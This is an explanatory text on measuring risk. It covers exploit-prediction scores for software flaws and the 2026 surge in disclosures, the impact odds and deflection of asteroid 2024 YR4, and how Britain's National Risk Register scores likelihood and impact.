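An EPSS score of 0.1 means a 10% chance that sensors somewhere will record an attempt to use the flaw in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the flaw. EPSS therefore gives the probability of a threat over a stated period, as RAND's formula requires, but for the whole internet rather than a particular target.

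Jacobs and colleagues tested the third version on the 30 days from 1 December 2022. When they grouped flaws by forecast probability, the share that attackers used in each group closely matched the forecast. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where zero is perfect. A low Brier score was easy to get because attackers used only about 4% of all flaws that month. Giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

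### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Three measures describe how well a patching rule works:

- Effort is the number of flaws the rule selects, often given as a share of all flaws.
- Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selects.
- Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers use.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers use 40 of them. A rule that selects 100 flaws, including 30 of the 40, has an effort of 10%, a coverage of 75% and an efficiency of 30%.

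The table gives results from the December 2022 test. The efficiency figures in the first two rows come from the 2023 paper, as quoted in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025). The last row is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
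| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 3.9% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | 45.5% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CISA's catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

A company that ran all this software and patched by severity would have had to fix about 110,000 flaws to cover 82% of those under attack. With EPSS it would have needed to fix just under 14,000, about an eighth as many. Patching by severity was still better than choosing at random, since the 110,000 flaws were 58.1% of the total and a random selection of that size would have covered only about that share of the attacked ones. The median company fixed close to 15% of its flaws in a month, and at that level the EPSS rule covered nearly three times as many attacked flaws as the severity rule.

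These results date from 2022, and EPSS has since reached its fifth version. The test also favored EPSS, because it measured success by the events EPSS was built to predict, as recorded by the same networks of sensors. A rule got as much credit for a flaw that exposed a trivial web page as for one that could shut down a hospital, so the severity score got no credit for including impact. Companies may also have wasted less work than the table implies. According to O'Reilly Radar's *Predict, Don’t Enumerate*, a working security chief could have told you that in 2019 she stopped treating every CVSS score of 9.8 as an emergency, although she still kept CVSS in her reports.

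### Comparisons by other researchers

EPSS looks weaker in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which compares four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws included 13 of them. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, but it put over half of all 600 in its top three bands, so following it would have saved little work. EPSS put only four flaws in its top three occupied bands. It scored nine of the 13 exploited flaws below 0.1 and had not yet scored three others.

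Koscinski and colleagues looked up earlier EPSS scores, taken on the first of each month, for all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Fewer than 20% had reached 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The researchers conclude that EPSS often fails to predict exploitation.

The 0.5 cut-off is a harsh test because even an accurate model can fail it. If a model correctly gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each, attackers will use about 100 of them, and none will have scored above 0.5. Practical rules therefore use thresholds nearer 0.1. The nine low scores among the Microsoft flaws are a more serious failing, because a threshold of 0.088 would probably have missed most of those flaws too.

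Shimizu and Hashimoto applied that threshold to 28,377 flaws. Security companies had publicly reported 90 of them as exploited. EPSS covered only 48.9% of those 90 flaws, while a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 90%. CISA's catalogue covered 86.7%, compared with 5.9% in the 2023 paper.

Most of this swing probably comes from what each study counted as exploitation. Sensors on the public internet mainly pick up mass attacks over networks, and they can detect only attacks that someone has programmed them to recognise. Security companies' reports and CISA's catalogue contain confirmed incidents, including some that few sensors would detect. A company worried about indiscriminate attacks should give more weight to the 2023 results, and a likely target for spies should give more to the later ones.

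Shimizu and Hashimoto recommend patching flaws that are in CISA's catalogue or score at least 0.088 on EPSS, provided that they also score 7 or more on CVSS. This rule cut the urgent list from 16,182 flaws to about 850, which included 85.6% of the 90 flaws in the test. Using CISA's catalogue alone caught slightly more of the 90 and was far more efficient, since 74.3% of the flaws it selected were among them, compared with 9.1% under the recommended rule. But CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, which is too late for the first victims, and the catalogue probably did well partly because it draws on the same kind of reports as the test.

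### From 30 days to a year

Under the formula for repeated periods, a 10% chance in 30 days becomes 1 − 0.9^(365/30), or about 72%, over a year. Hellsten and colleagues applied this formula to flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers shut down in 2015. They wanted a longer period because criminals seeking money seldom attack such equipment, so its 30-day scores are very low. Among 113 flaws with full scores, the median rose from 0.03 over 30 days to 0.35 over a year.

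Hellsten and colleagues assume that the score stays constant, which they call naive. The calculation also treats months as independent. Suppose 100 flaws each have a 10% chance of attack this month. If attackers choose afresh every month, they will use about 72 of the flaws within a year, but if they keep returning to the same ten, they will use only ten. In both cases, a forecaster who cannot tell which flaws attackers will choose would correctly give each one 10% for the first month.

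Attackers prefer some flaws to others. In the data behind the 2023 paper, they used 12,243 different flaws over six and a half years, and almost 8,000 in December 2022 alone. A flaw that attackers have ignored for months may therefore be safer than its first score suggested. But its chance of being attacked can jump when somebody publishes attack code. According to Hellsten and colleagues' summary, Tan and colleagues found that an average of 677 flaws changed score each day, and that rises were more than three times as common as falls.

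Converting every score in the same way does not change their order, so a company does not need to convert them to choose this month's patches. The conversion matters when the company compares a flaw with a danger stated per year, or decides whether to keep using old equipment that it can never patch.

### What the forecast leaves out

EPSS does not estimate the harm an attack would do or take account of the defences on a particular network. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on a laptop to find the chance that attackers exploit at least one of them within 30 days. Even if the flaws are independent, the result is the chance that attackers exploit at least one of them somewhere in the world, which may be far higher than the chance that they exploit one on that laptop.

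For example, a company might have a flaw with an EPSS score of 0.4 on a test server and another with a score of 0.02 in its payroll system. Suppose that if attackers are using either flaw, they have a 5% chance of reaching this company and succeeding. The loss would be £2,000 for the test server and £1 million for the payroll system. The expected loss over 30 days is 0.4 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £40 for the test server and 0.02 × 0.05 × £1 million = £1,000 for the payroll system. Ranking by EPSS alone would put them in the wrong order. If isolating the payroll system cuts the 5% chance to 0.1%, its expected loss falls to £20 without a patch.

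Mitigation succeeds here if it lowers the expected loss over the next patching period. The number of patches installed doesn't measure that, and coverage measures it only if every attacked flaw would do the same damage. Abdullahi (2026) likewise argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams need to know about exploitation, the exposure of their equipment and the effect on their business.

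Combining the scores can understate large differences in threat, much as FEMA's small weight on threat did in the city grants. Hellsten and colleagues propose a priority score that multiplies CVSS by a factor for operational urgency and by 1 + EPSS. If the chance of attack rises from 1% to 50%, the threat is fifty times as great, but 1 + EPSS rises only from 1.01 to 1.5, so the priority rises by less than half. They present the formula as a rule of thumb that nobody has yet validated.

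CISA uses a decision tree, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which involves no arithmetic. Analysts assess whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether the attack could be automated, how much control attackers would gain, and how much the system matters to the organisation and the public. These factors determine which of four instructions applies, from "Track" to "Act". The method accounts for impact and local circumstances, but it doesn't produce a probability, so the result can't be compared with other risks.

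### The surge of 2026

In April 2026 the American standards agency NIST stopped trying to analyse every published flaw. Its National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, and many companies rely on those details. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff could not keep up, even though they analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year.

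NIST now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that an executive order defines as critical, according to the news site ITPro. It still lists the others, but as "lowest priority", and it set aside its backlog of flaws published before March. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw had supplied one.

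The first of these criteria concerns threat, and the other two mainly concern impact. None is a forecast, so a flaw that attackers are likely to use next month can get the lowest priority if it is in ordinary commercial software. NIST accepts that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and lets users ask it to analyse a flaw. The decision could also weaken EPSS, whose third version took severity details, types of flaw and makers' names from NIST's database.

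NIST did not attribute the growth to AI, and early in the year there was little sign that AI had caused it. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports 20,293 newly catalogued flaws from January to April, 46% more than expected, and raises the projection for the year to 65,632. Gamblin, who co-writes FIRST's forecasts, traced most of the excess to two organisations that were cataloguing more flaws, many of them already known. Flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of the total.

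The 46% overshoot is relative to a baseline of 43,757 for the year. FIRST's February forecast had a much higher median of 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The new projection was only about 10% above that median.

Gamblin also estimated what share of the extra flaws would need quick action because they were in CISA's catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10%. The estimates for the two growing organisations were 0.6% and 0.7%. FIRST's June update reached a similar conclusion about flaws in general. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the update as finding that total disclosures had risen sharply, partly because of AI-assisted discovery, while the number of flaws that attackers were using or were likely to use had stayed largely flat. But this measure depends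 partly on EPSS, and new flaws may score low because they have had little time to attract the attack code and online references that raise a score.

By November the count was well beyond the June projection. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 flaws by the morning of 14 November, and that the security company VulnCheck had passed 100,000 the day before. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searches. Few of the flaws are formally credited to an AI developer. VulnCheck attributed only 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest came from many researchers and companies using AI tools.

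The number of exploited flaws was also no longer flat. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports the count by Google's threat researchers, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to CISA's catalogue.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| Additions to CISA's catalogue | 224 | 324 by 27 November |

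Google's figures amount to about 18 exploited flaws a month, up from 11 in 2025. By both Google's and CISA's counts, the number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the total. Cornelißen reports, however, that VulnCheck found the exploited share steady at about 1.4%, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total. FIRST was right that the total exaggerates the growth in danger, but the number of exploited flaws, which it had found to be flat, rose within the year.

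### Whether past attacks are still a guide

According to the trade magazine CSO, Anthropic advises handling the coming surge of bugs by patching the flaws on CISA's list first, then every flaw above a chosen EPSS threshold. daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* reports that some security leaders object that EPSS relies on old data and is obsolete now that attackers move so quickly.

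The evidence for this objection is mixed. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23.43% of known exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). EPSS can't help with these because it scores only published flaws. Their share had fallen from 28.93% in 2025, but the median time from publication to known exploitation had also fallen.

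Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of particular high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of previously unknown ones. They also found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws those patches reveal. This could make EPSS's predictions less accurate, since published attack code and the number of references to a flaw were among the strongest influences on its third version. An attacker who builds a private tool from the patch within a day or two may strike before either signal appears. With attacks that fast, even a perfect score would be of little use to a company that patches once a month.

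Attackers might also start choosing low-scoring flaws because defenders leave them open, like the terrorist in Brown and Cox's example who reads the published ranking. In 2023 Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that this was happening.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over the previous model, but the company released the new version on 15 June, before disclosures passed 10,000 a month. A better test of the objection would be to take the flaws that scored about 10% on some day in the autumn and count how many of them attackers exploited in the next 30 days. If the share was well above 10%, past attacks would have become a poor guide. Newly published flaws would need a separate count, because EPSS was already scoring about 330,000 flaws in May, and accurate forecasts for those could hide inaccurate ones for the new flaws.

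## Asteroids and the chance of impact by a given date

Few catastrophic risks have components that can be measured as well as those of an asteroid impact. An asteroid's path is set almost entirely by gravity, so astronomers can calculate decades ahead whether it might hit the Earth, and on which day. They can also estimate its size and speed, which determine the energy an impact would release. By contrast, a forecast of which software flaws attackers will use can go out of date within weeks, because attackers change their minds.

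The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how the estimated chance of an impact can change. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Seven weeks later, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 was 3.1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls this the highest chance the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within another week, the estimate had fallen to 0.004%.

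### From an orbit to a probability

Astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the stars on several nights and find the orbit that fits best. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. A computer can draw thousands of these orbits at random, follow each one forward under the gravity of the Sun, planets and Moon, and count the collisions. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) uses this method to estimate the chance that the asteroid will hit the Moon. Of 10,000 sampled orbits, 426 hit the Moon on 22 December 2032, a probability of 4.26%.

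The calculation gives the date of a possible impact as well as its probability. The orbits of 2024 YR4 and the Earth nearly cross at one point, which the Earth reaches in late December every year. The asteroid returns about every four years, and the two can collide only if they reach that point at the same time. The 3.1% was therefore the chance of an impact on a single day in December 2032. Spreading it evenly over the years to 2032 would give an annual chance of about 0.4%, which would overstate the risk in the earlier years and understate it in 2032.

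### Why the probability rose and then collapsed

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) recalculated the asteroid's orbit almost daily in early 2025. The table shows how far from the Earth JPL expected the asteroid to pass in 2032. The margin is three standard errors on either side.

| Date in 2025 | Expected distance | Margin | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7,000 km | ±1,605,000 km | 1.2% |
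| 6 February | 88,000 km | ±819,000 km | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 123,000 km | ±458,000 km | 3.1% |
| 20 February | 241,000 km | ±291,000 km | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 268,000 km | ±207,000 km | 0.004% |

A simple formula comes close to JPL's results. If the possible positions follow a bell curve along a line through the Earth, the chance of a hit is about

P = w / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the expected distance, σ is one standard error and w is the width of the target. The Earth is 12,700 km wide, but its gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss, so w is about 16,800 km. On 18 February d was 123,000 km and σ was about 153,000 km, which gives 3.2%.

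Better measurements make σ smaller. The Earth then fills more of the remaining range of positions, which raises the first part of the formula. But once σ is smaller than d, the Earth lies in the tail of the curve, and the second part falls very quickly. For a fixed distance, the chance is highest when σ equals d. The two were nearly equal on 18 February, but five days later d was almost four times σ.

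The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) described the rise as "an expected result" of learning more about the orbit. A rise is expected only while the Earth stays within the range. If new measurements halve the range, the Earth has roughly an even chance of being in the half that remains, so an estimate of 1% becomes either 2% or zero, which still averages 1%. If astronomers had been sure that the estimate would rise, they should have raised it already. Early measurements rule out an impact for most asteroids, and the public hears about the few whose range still includes the Earth after several rounds of measurements.

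Estimates of impact probability are uncertain. At the peak, JPL put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, ESA's centre at 2.8% and the Italian service NEODyS at 2.3%, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. Gizmodo quotes a JPL warning that such figures can easily be wrong by a factor of a few, and occasionally by ten or more. The 2032 impact was later formally ruled out, on 8 March according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

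### The Moon

As the asteroid's expected path moved away from the Earth, it moved towards the Moon. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 0.8% in mid-February 2025 and 1.7% a few days later. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in May, the figure was about 4%. An impact on the Moon would not have harmed people on the Earth directly, but the debris could have damaged satellites and endangered astronauts.

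By then the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes, which would not see it again until 2028. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Webb telescope detected it on 18 and 26 February 2026. The new measurements cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32. They show that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre in 2032, give or take 800 km, and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* records that NASA and ESA announced the result on 5 March.

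The bell-curve formula also works here. Before the new observations, the band of positions that would result in a lunar impact was 2,630 km wide. Its centre was about 9,800 km from the expected position, and the standard error was 23,000 km. These figures give a 4.2% chance of impact. After the observations, the nearest edge of the band was 28 standard errors from the expected position.

### From size and speed to the Palermo scale

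The energy of an impact is half the asteroid's mass times the square of its speed. Astronomers can calculate the speed precisely from the orbit. 2024 YR4 would have approached at 13 km per second, and the Earth's gravity would have accelerated it to about 17. The mass is harder to estimate, because astronomers usually know only how bright an asteroid is, and a small pale one can look the same as a large dark one. Early estimates of the width of 2024 YR4 ran from 40 to 90 metres. Mass grows with the cube of the width, so an asteroid at the top of that range would have released about 11 times as much energy as one at the bottom.

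Astronomers combine energy, probability and date in the Palermo scale, which Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, designed for specialists. The score is

PS = log₁₀(P / (f × T)),

where P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the background rate, meaning the yearly rate of impacts at least as energetic from all asteroids and comets. They estimate this rate as

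f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8),

with the energy E in megatons of TNT. A score of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as a random one of at least that energy before the same date. A score of −2 means that it is a hundredth as likely, and +1 that it is ten times as likely.

In early 2025, NASA put the width of asteroid 2024 YR4 at 55 metres and its impact speed at 17.32 km per second. Chesley and colleagues use a standard density of 2,600 kg per cubic metre for such asteroids. The probability of impact peaked on 18 February, 7.84 years before the possible impact, and Borzych gives the exact figure as 3.07%.

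- The mass of a sphere of that size is π/6 × 2,600 × 55³, or about 227 million kg.
- The energy is ½ × 227 million × 17,320², or 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is 8.1 megatons.
- The background rate is 0.03 × 8.1^(−0.8), or 0.0056 a year, about one impact every 178 years.
- Over 7.84 years, the background comes to 0.044.
- The ratio is 0.0307 / 0.044, or 0.70, and its logarithm is −0.16.

JPL's monitoring system used a slightly lower energy, 7.7 megatons, and listed a score of −0.18. On either figure, the asteroid was about two-thirds as likely to hit as a random object of at least that energy by the same date. The asteroid is somewhat larger according to Webb's later data. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports a width of 60.8 metres, which would have raised the score to about −0.05.

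The background rate matters far more than the width. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides for an IAWN meeting, gives the average time between impacts of this size as about 5,000 years, 28 times as long as the formula implies. With that rate, the peak score would have been about +1.3, or 20 times the background. The formula is a simple curve that Chesley and colleagues fitted to estimates from 1994, which came largely from lunar crater counts. It still gives specialists a common standard, but if it overstates the frequency of small impacts more than that of large ones, it ranks small asteroids too low.

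The Palermo score also falls as the possible impact date gets further away, because more random impacts would be expected in the meantime. If the same 3.07% had applied to a date 78 years away, the score would have been −1.16 instead of −0.16, although the impact would have been just as likely and just as destructive. Chesley and colleagues therefore also calculate the expected energy, the probability times the energy, which for 2024 YR4 was 0.25 megatons whatever the date. Expected energy is closer to RAND's definition of risk, while the Palermo score is more useful for deciding which asteroid astronomers should observe first. The Torino scale, a simpler 0-to-10 scale for the public, leaves out the time remaining and gives the same score to an impact in 90 days as to one in 90 years.

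Ranking asteroids by impact probability alone can give the wrong order. ESA noted that the impact probability of 2024 YR4 had risen above the 2.7% that astronomers briefly gave Apophis in 2004. But Apophis is about 335 metres wide, and its expected impact energy was roughly a hundred times that of 2024 YR4.

None of these measures includes the number of people at risk, so an explosion over an empty ocean gets the same score as one over a city. NASA expected an asteroid of 40 to 60 metres to explode in the air, which could shatter windows or cause minor structural damage across a city, while one of 90 metres might collapse houses. To estimate casualties, NASA (2026) models the blast, heat and tsunami from many possible impacts and combines the results with maps of where people live.

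### What warning time does to vulnerability

If the event is an asteroid on a collision course, vulnerability is the chance that nobody stops it. This chance is close to 100% without a spacecraft, and otherwise depends heavily on how early the warning comes.

NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, compared with the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. It changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, and debris flying off the surface provided more than half of the push.

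Such a small change in speed can be enough because its effect accumulates. A push along the asteroid's path changes how long every later orbit takes. If the orbit around the Sun is nearly circular, the asteroid's position shifts by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. The table applies this to a lone asteroid with the same mass as Dimorphos. For comparison, the Earth's radius is about 6,400 km.

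| Time between push and impact | Shift from a push like DART's | Change in speed needed to shift by one Earth radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 260 km | 67 mm per second |
| 5 years | 1,300 km | 13 mm per second |
| 10 years | 2,600 km | 6.7 mm per second |
| 25 years | 6,400 km | 2.7 mm per second |

2024 YR4 has perhaps a fourteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, so the same push would change its speed by about 38 millimetres per second. That would shift it by about 14,000 km in four years, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss, but by only 3,600 km in one year. These distances are rough estimates, partly because the asteroid's orbit is far from circular. A push that hard might also break it into pieces that could still hit the Earth.

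If the chance of impact had still been 3% when the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, astronomers could not have improved the estimate much from the ground until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. Space agencies would therefore have had to start building a spacecraft while the odds were still about 30 to 1 against an impact.

An international group of space agencies normally considers planning a mission when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met these conditions, but on 5 February 2025 the group decided that it was too early to recommend a mission and planned to reconsider around the end of April. This was sensible, since waiting would take less than three months and might settle the question, as it did.

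Mitigation could also succeed without deflecting the asteroid. Astronomers would eventually be able to calculate from its orbit where it would land, and governments could evacuate the area. Evacuation would not change the chance of impact, but it would greatly reduce the deaths.

### The search targets

Most impacts would come without years of warning unless astronomers had already found the asteroid. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, which could cause a global disaster if they hit. It met the goal two or three years late. In 2011 astronomers using its WISE space telescope estimated that there were about 981 of these asteroids, of which surveys had found 911, or 93%.

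A 2005 US law set the harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA told Congress in 2007 that its budget did not allow a new search programme. By the deadline, surveys had found only about 40% of an estimated 25,000, and the share was still below half in 2025. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat, is due to launch no earlier than September 2027. NASA designed it to find two-thirds of the asteroids in this size range within five years, so the 90% goal will probably be met more than a decade late.

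These goals set a share of asteroids to find by a date, so people can tell when a goal has been missed, which FEMA's grant formula did not allow. Calculating the share requires an estimate of how many asteroids remain undiscovered. Astronomers base this estimate partly on how often surveys find objects that are already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids found by a new survey are already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. The true share may be lower, because an asteroid whose orbit makes it hard to detect can escape every survey.

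The share is also of asteroids, not of expected harm. 2024 YR4, at about 60 metres, is too small to be covered by either goal. So was the object of about 20 metres that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, which astronomers had not detected beforehand. The explosion damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

### How finding an asteroid lowers the risk

Finding an asteroid usually lowers the estimated risk of an impact, even though the asteroid's path is unchanged. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids wider than 1 km, and one hits the Earth every 500,000 years on average. The chance of an impact in the next century is then 0.02%. If astronomers find 950 of them and calculate that none will hit in that time, only the other 50 still contribute, and the residual risk after the search is 0.001%.

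Before the search, there was a 0.019% chance that one of the 950 asteroids it found would be on course to hit within the century, which would have raised the estimate to nearly 100%. Averaged over that outcome and the one in which none of them is on course, the estimate after the search is the same 0.02% as before. The search therefore reduces the expected harm only if people can use its findings to deflect an asteroid or evacuate. If deflection works four times out of five, a fifth of the 0.019% remains, or 0.0038%. Adding the 0.001% from the undiscovered asteroids gives 0.0048%, about a quarter of the original risk.

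Chesley and colleagues define the background rate as the long-run rate of impacts from all asteroids and comets. The danger from undiscovered ones alone would make a poor fixed reference, because it shrinks as astronomers catalogue more of them. This reduction also has a time limit, since astronomers generally check for impacts only about a century ahead and must keep the orbits up to date.

More searching will also bring more alarms. Borzych expects NEO Surveyor and the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Many will be small and fade quickly, so de Wit and colleagues warn that follow-up observations, rather than discoveries, may become the bottleneck.

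### What other catastrophic risks lack

The number of large asteroids near the Earth hardly changes in a century, so astronomers can rule them out one at a time. Nobody can do the same for engineered viruses or AI systems, because people keep making new ones. Unlike a terrorist, an asteroid that looks safe today also cannot adapt to being watched.

Craters on the Moon record billions of years of impacts, yet estimates of how often a 60-metre object hits the Earth still differ by a factor of 28. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Governments also usually cannot test a remedy for one at full scale on a harmless target and measure the result to the minute, as NASA did with the asteroid Dimorphos.

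## National risk registers in Britain and the United States

A national government has to compare pandemics with floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks, which requires a common scale and period. Britain's government does this in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that it updates continually. It publishes a version for emergency planners and businesses, the National Risk Register. The latest edition came out in July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

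### How the British register scores a risk

For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that experts consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. The period is two years for "malicious" risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because attackers' plans can change much more quickly.

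According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack as a single percentage that combines the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. In RAND's terms, that percentage is roughly the threat probability multiplied by the vulnerability. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low figure reflects few attackers or good defences.

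Each percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table convert the bands into annual rates, assuming that the rate is constant.

| Score | Chance within the period | Annual rate, other risks (five years) | Annual rate, malicious risks (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
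| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13.4% |

The government uses the same bands for both kinds of risk "to allow like-for-like comparison", but the different periods prevent this. An attack with a 3% chance over two years scores 3. At a constant rate, its chance over five years would be 7.3%, and a flood with a 7.3% chance over five years scores 4. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new entry for a cyber attack on the water supply has a likelihood of 5–25%. A pandemic is in the same band, but its likelihood covers five years rather than two, so the band implies an annual rate about two and a half times as high for the cyber attack.

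That factor is a little over half the width of a band, so it changes only some scores. Officials could remove the discrepancy by converting the five-year figures to two years, without having to predict what attackers will do in five years' time.

Departments score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the results into one score from 1 to 5. For deaths, a score of 1 means one to eight, and a score of 5 means more than 1,000. Scores can change a great deal between editions. A failure of the water supply moved from the lowest impact band in the 2025 register to the highest in the 2026 edition, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services.

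### The entry for a pandemic

The 2025 register describes a respiratory pandemic in which half the population falls ill. Of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. The figures imply a population of about 67 million:

- 0.5 × 67 million = 33.5 million people fall ill.
- 0.04 × 33.5 million = 1.34 million need hospital treatment.
- 0.025 × 33.5 million = 837,500 die, which the register rounds to 840,000.

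The likelihood is 5–25% over five years. Multiplying it by the scenario's death toll gives an expected 42,000 to 210,000 deaths over the period, or 8,400 to 42,000 a year. This is a rough guide because the scenario is only one point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. The 2026 guide also gives the likelihood for an infection rate of "up to 50%", so it is unclear whether 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic this bad or of any pandemic up to that size.

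The impact score understates the worst disasters because the scale stops at 5. A disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 840,000 or caused human extinction. Each band covers numbers about five times as large as the one below, so if the scale continued in the same steps, 840,000 deaths would score 9.

The entry also would not show whether efforts to reduce the risk had worked. Its scenario assumes that neither government action nor changes in behaviour slow the disease, so better vaccines would leave the 840,000 deaths unchanged. Even if the department allowed for vaccines that prevented 90% of the deaths, the remaining 84,000 would still score 5. The score for deaths would drop to 4 only if vaccines prevented about 99.9% of them. An unmitigated scenario helps planners decide how much equipment to stockpile, but ministers also need an estimate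 of the residual risk to know whether their spending has made the country safer.

Mitigation did change the register in 2026, when the government removed the entry for disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had become less dependent on them, according to Defence Online (2026). This lower dependence reduced the impact of a cut-off without reducing the threat from Russia.

### Risks that build slowly

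The register covers only "acute" risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. "Chronic" risks are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change and growing antibiotic resistance. They last appeared in the register in 2020. The government then assessed them separately and kept that work classified until July 2025, when it published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

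The analysis lists 26 chronic risks and gives no probabilities for them. The government says such risks are "systemic and enduring", which makes the usual probabilistic methods less effective. It would indeed be pointless to estimate the chance that climate change will happen in the next five years, because it is already happening, but the harm from a chronic risk can still be estimated over a stated period. The analysis puts the cost of serious and organised crime at £47 billion a year, or £235 billion over five years. A sudden disaster with a 25% chance of happening in five years and a cost of £50 billion has an expected cost of £12.5 billion. The two figures can be compared, although neither shows how much of the loss a policy could prevent.

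Officials reviewed research, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how chronic risks affect one another, rather than estimating probabilities. They suggest a similar exercise for organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It traces the consequences of one scenario from one year to 20 years ahead, then chooses the three most important responses. The exercise can reveal problems that a list of separate risks would miss, but a finance minister couldn't use it to decide which problem to deal with first.

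A count of the links between risks is the nearest thing to a ranking. The weakening of international institutions directly affects the most other risks, and the UK government takes this as a reason to give that risk priority. However, the count gives every link the same weight, and a risk with many weak links may do less harm than one with a few strong ones.

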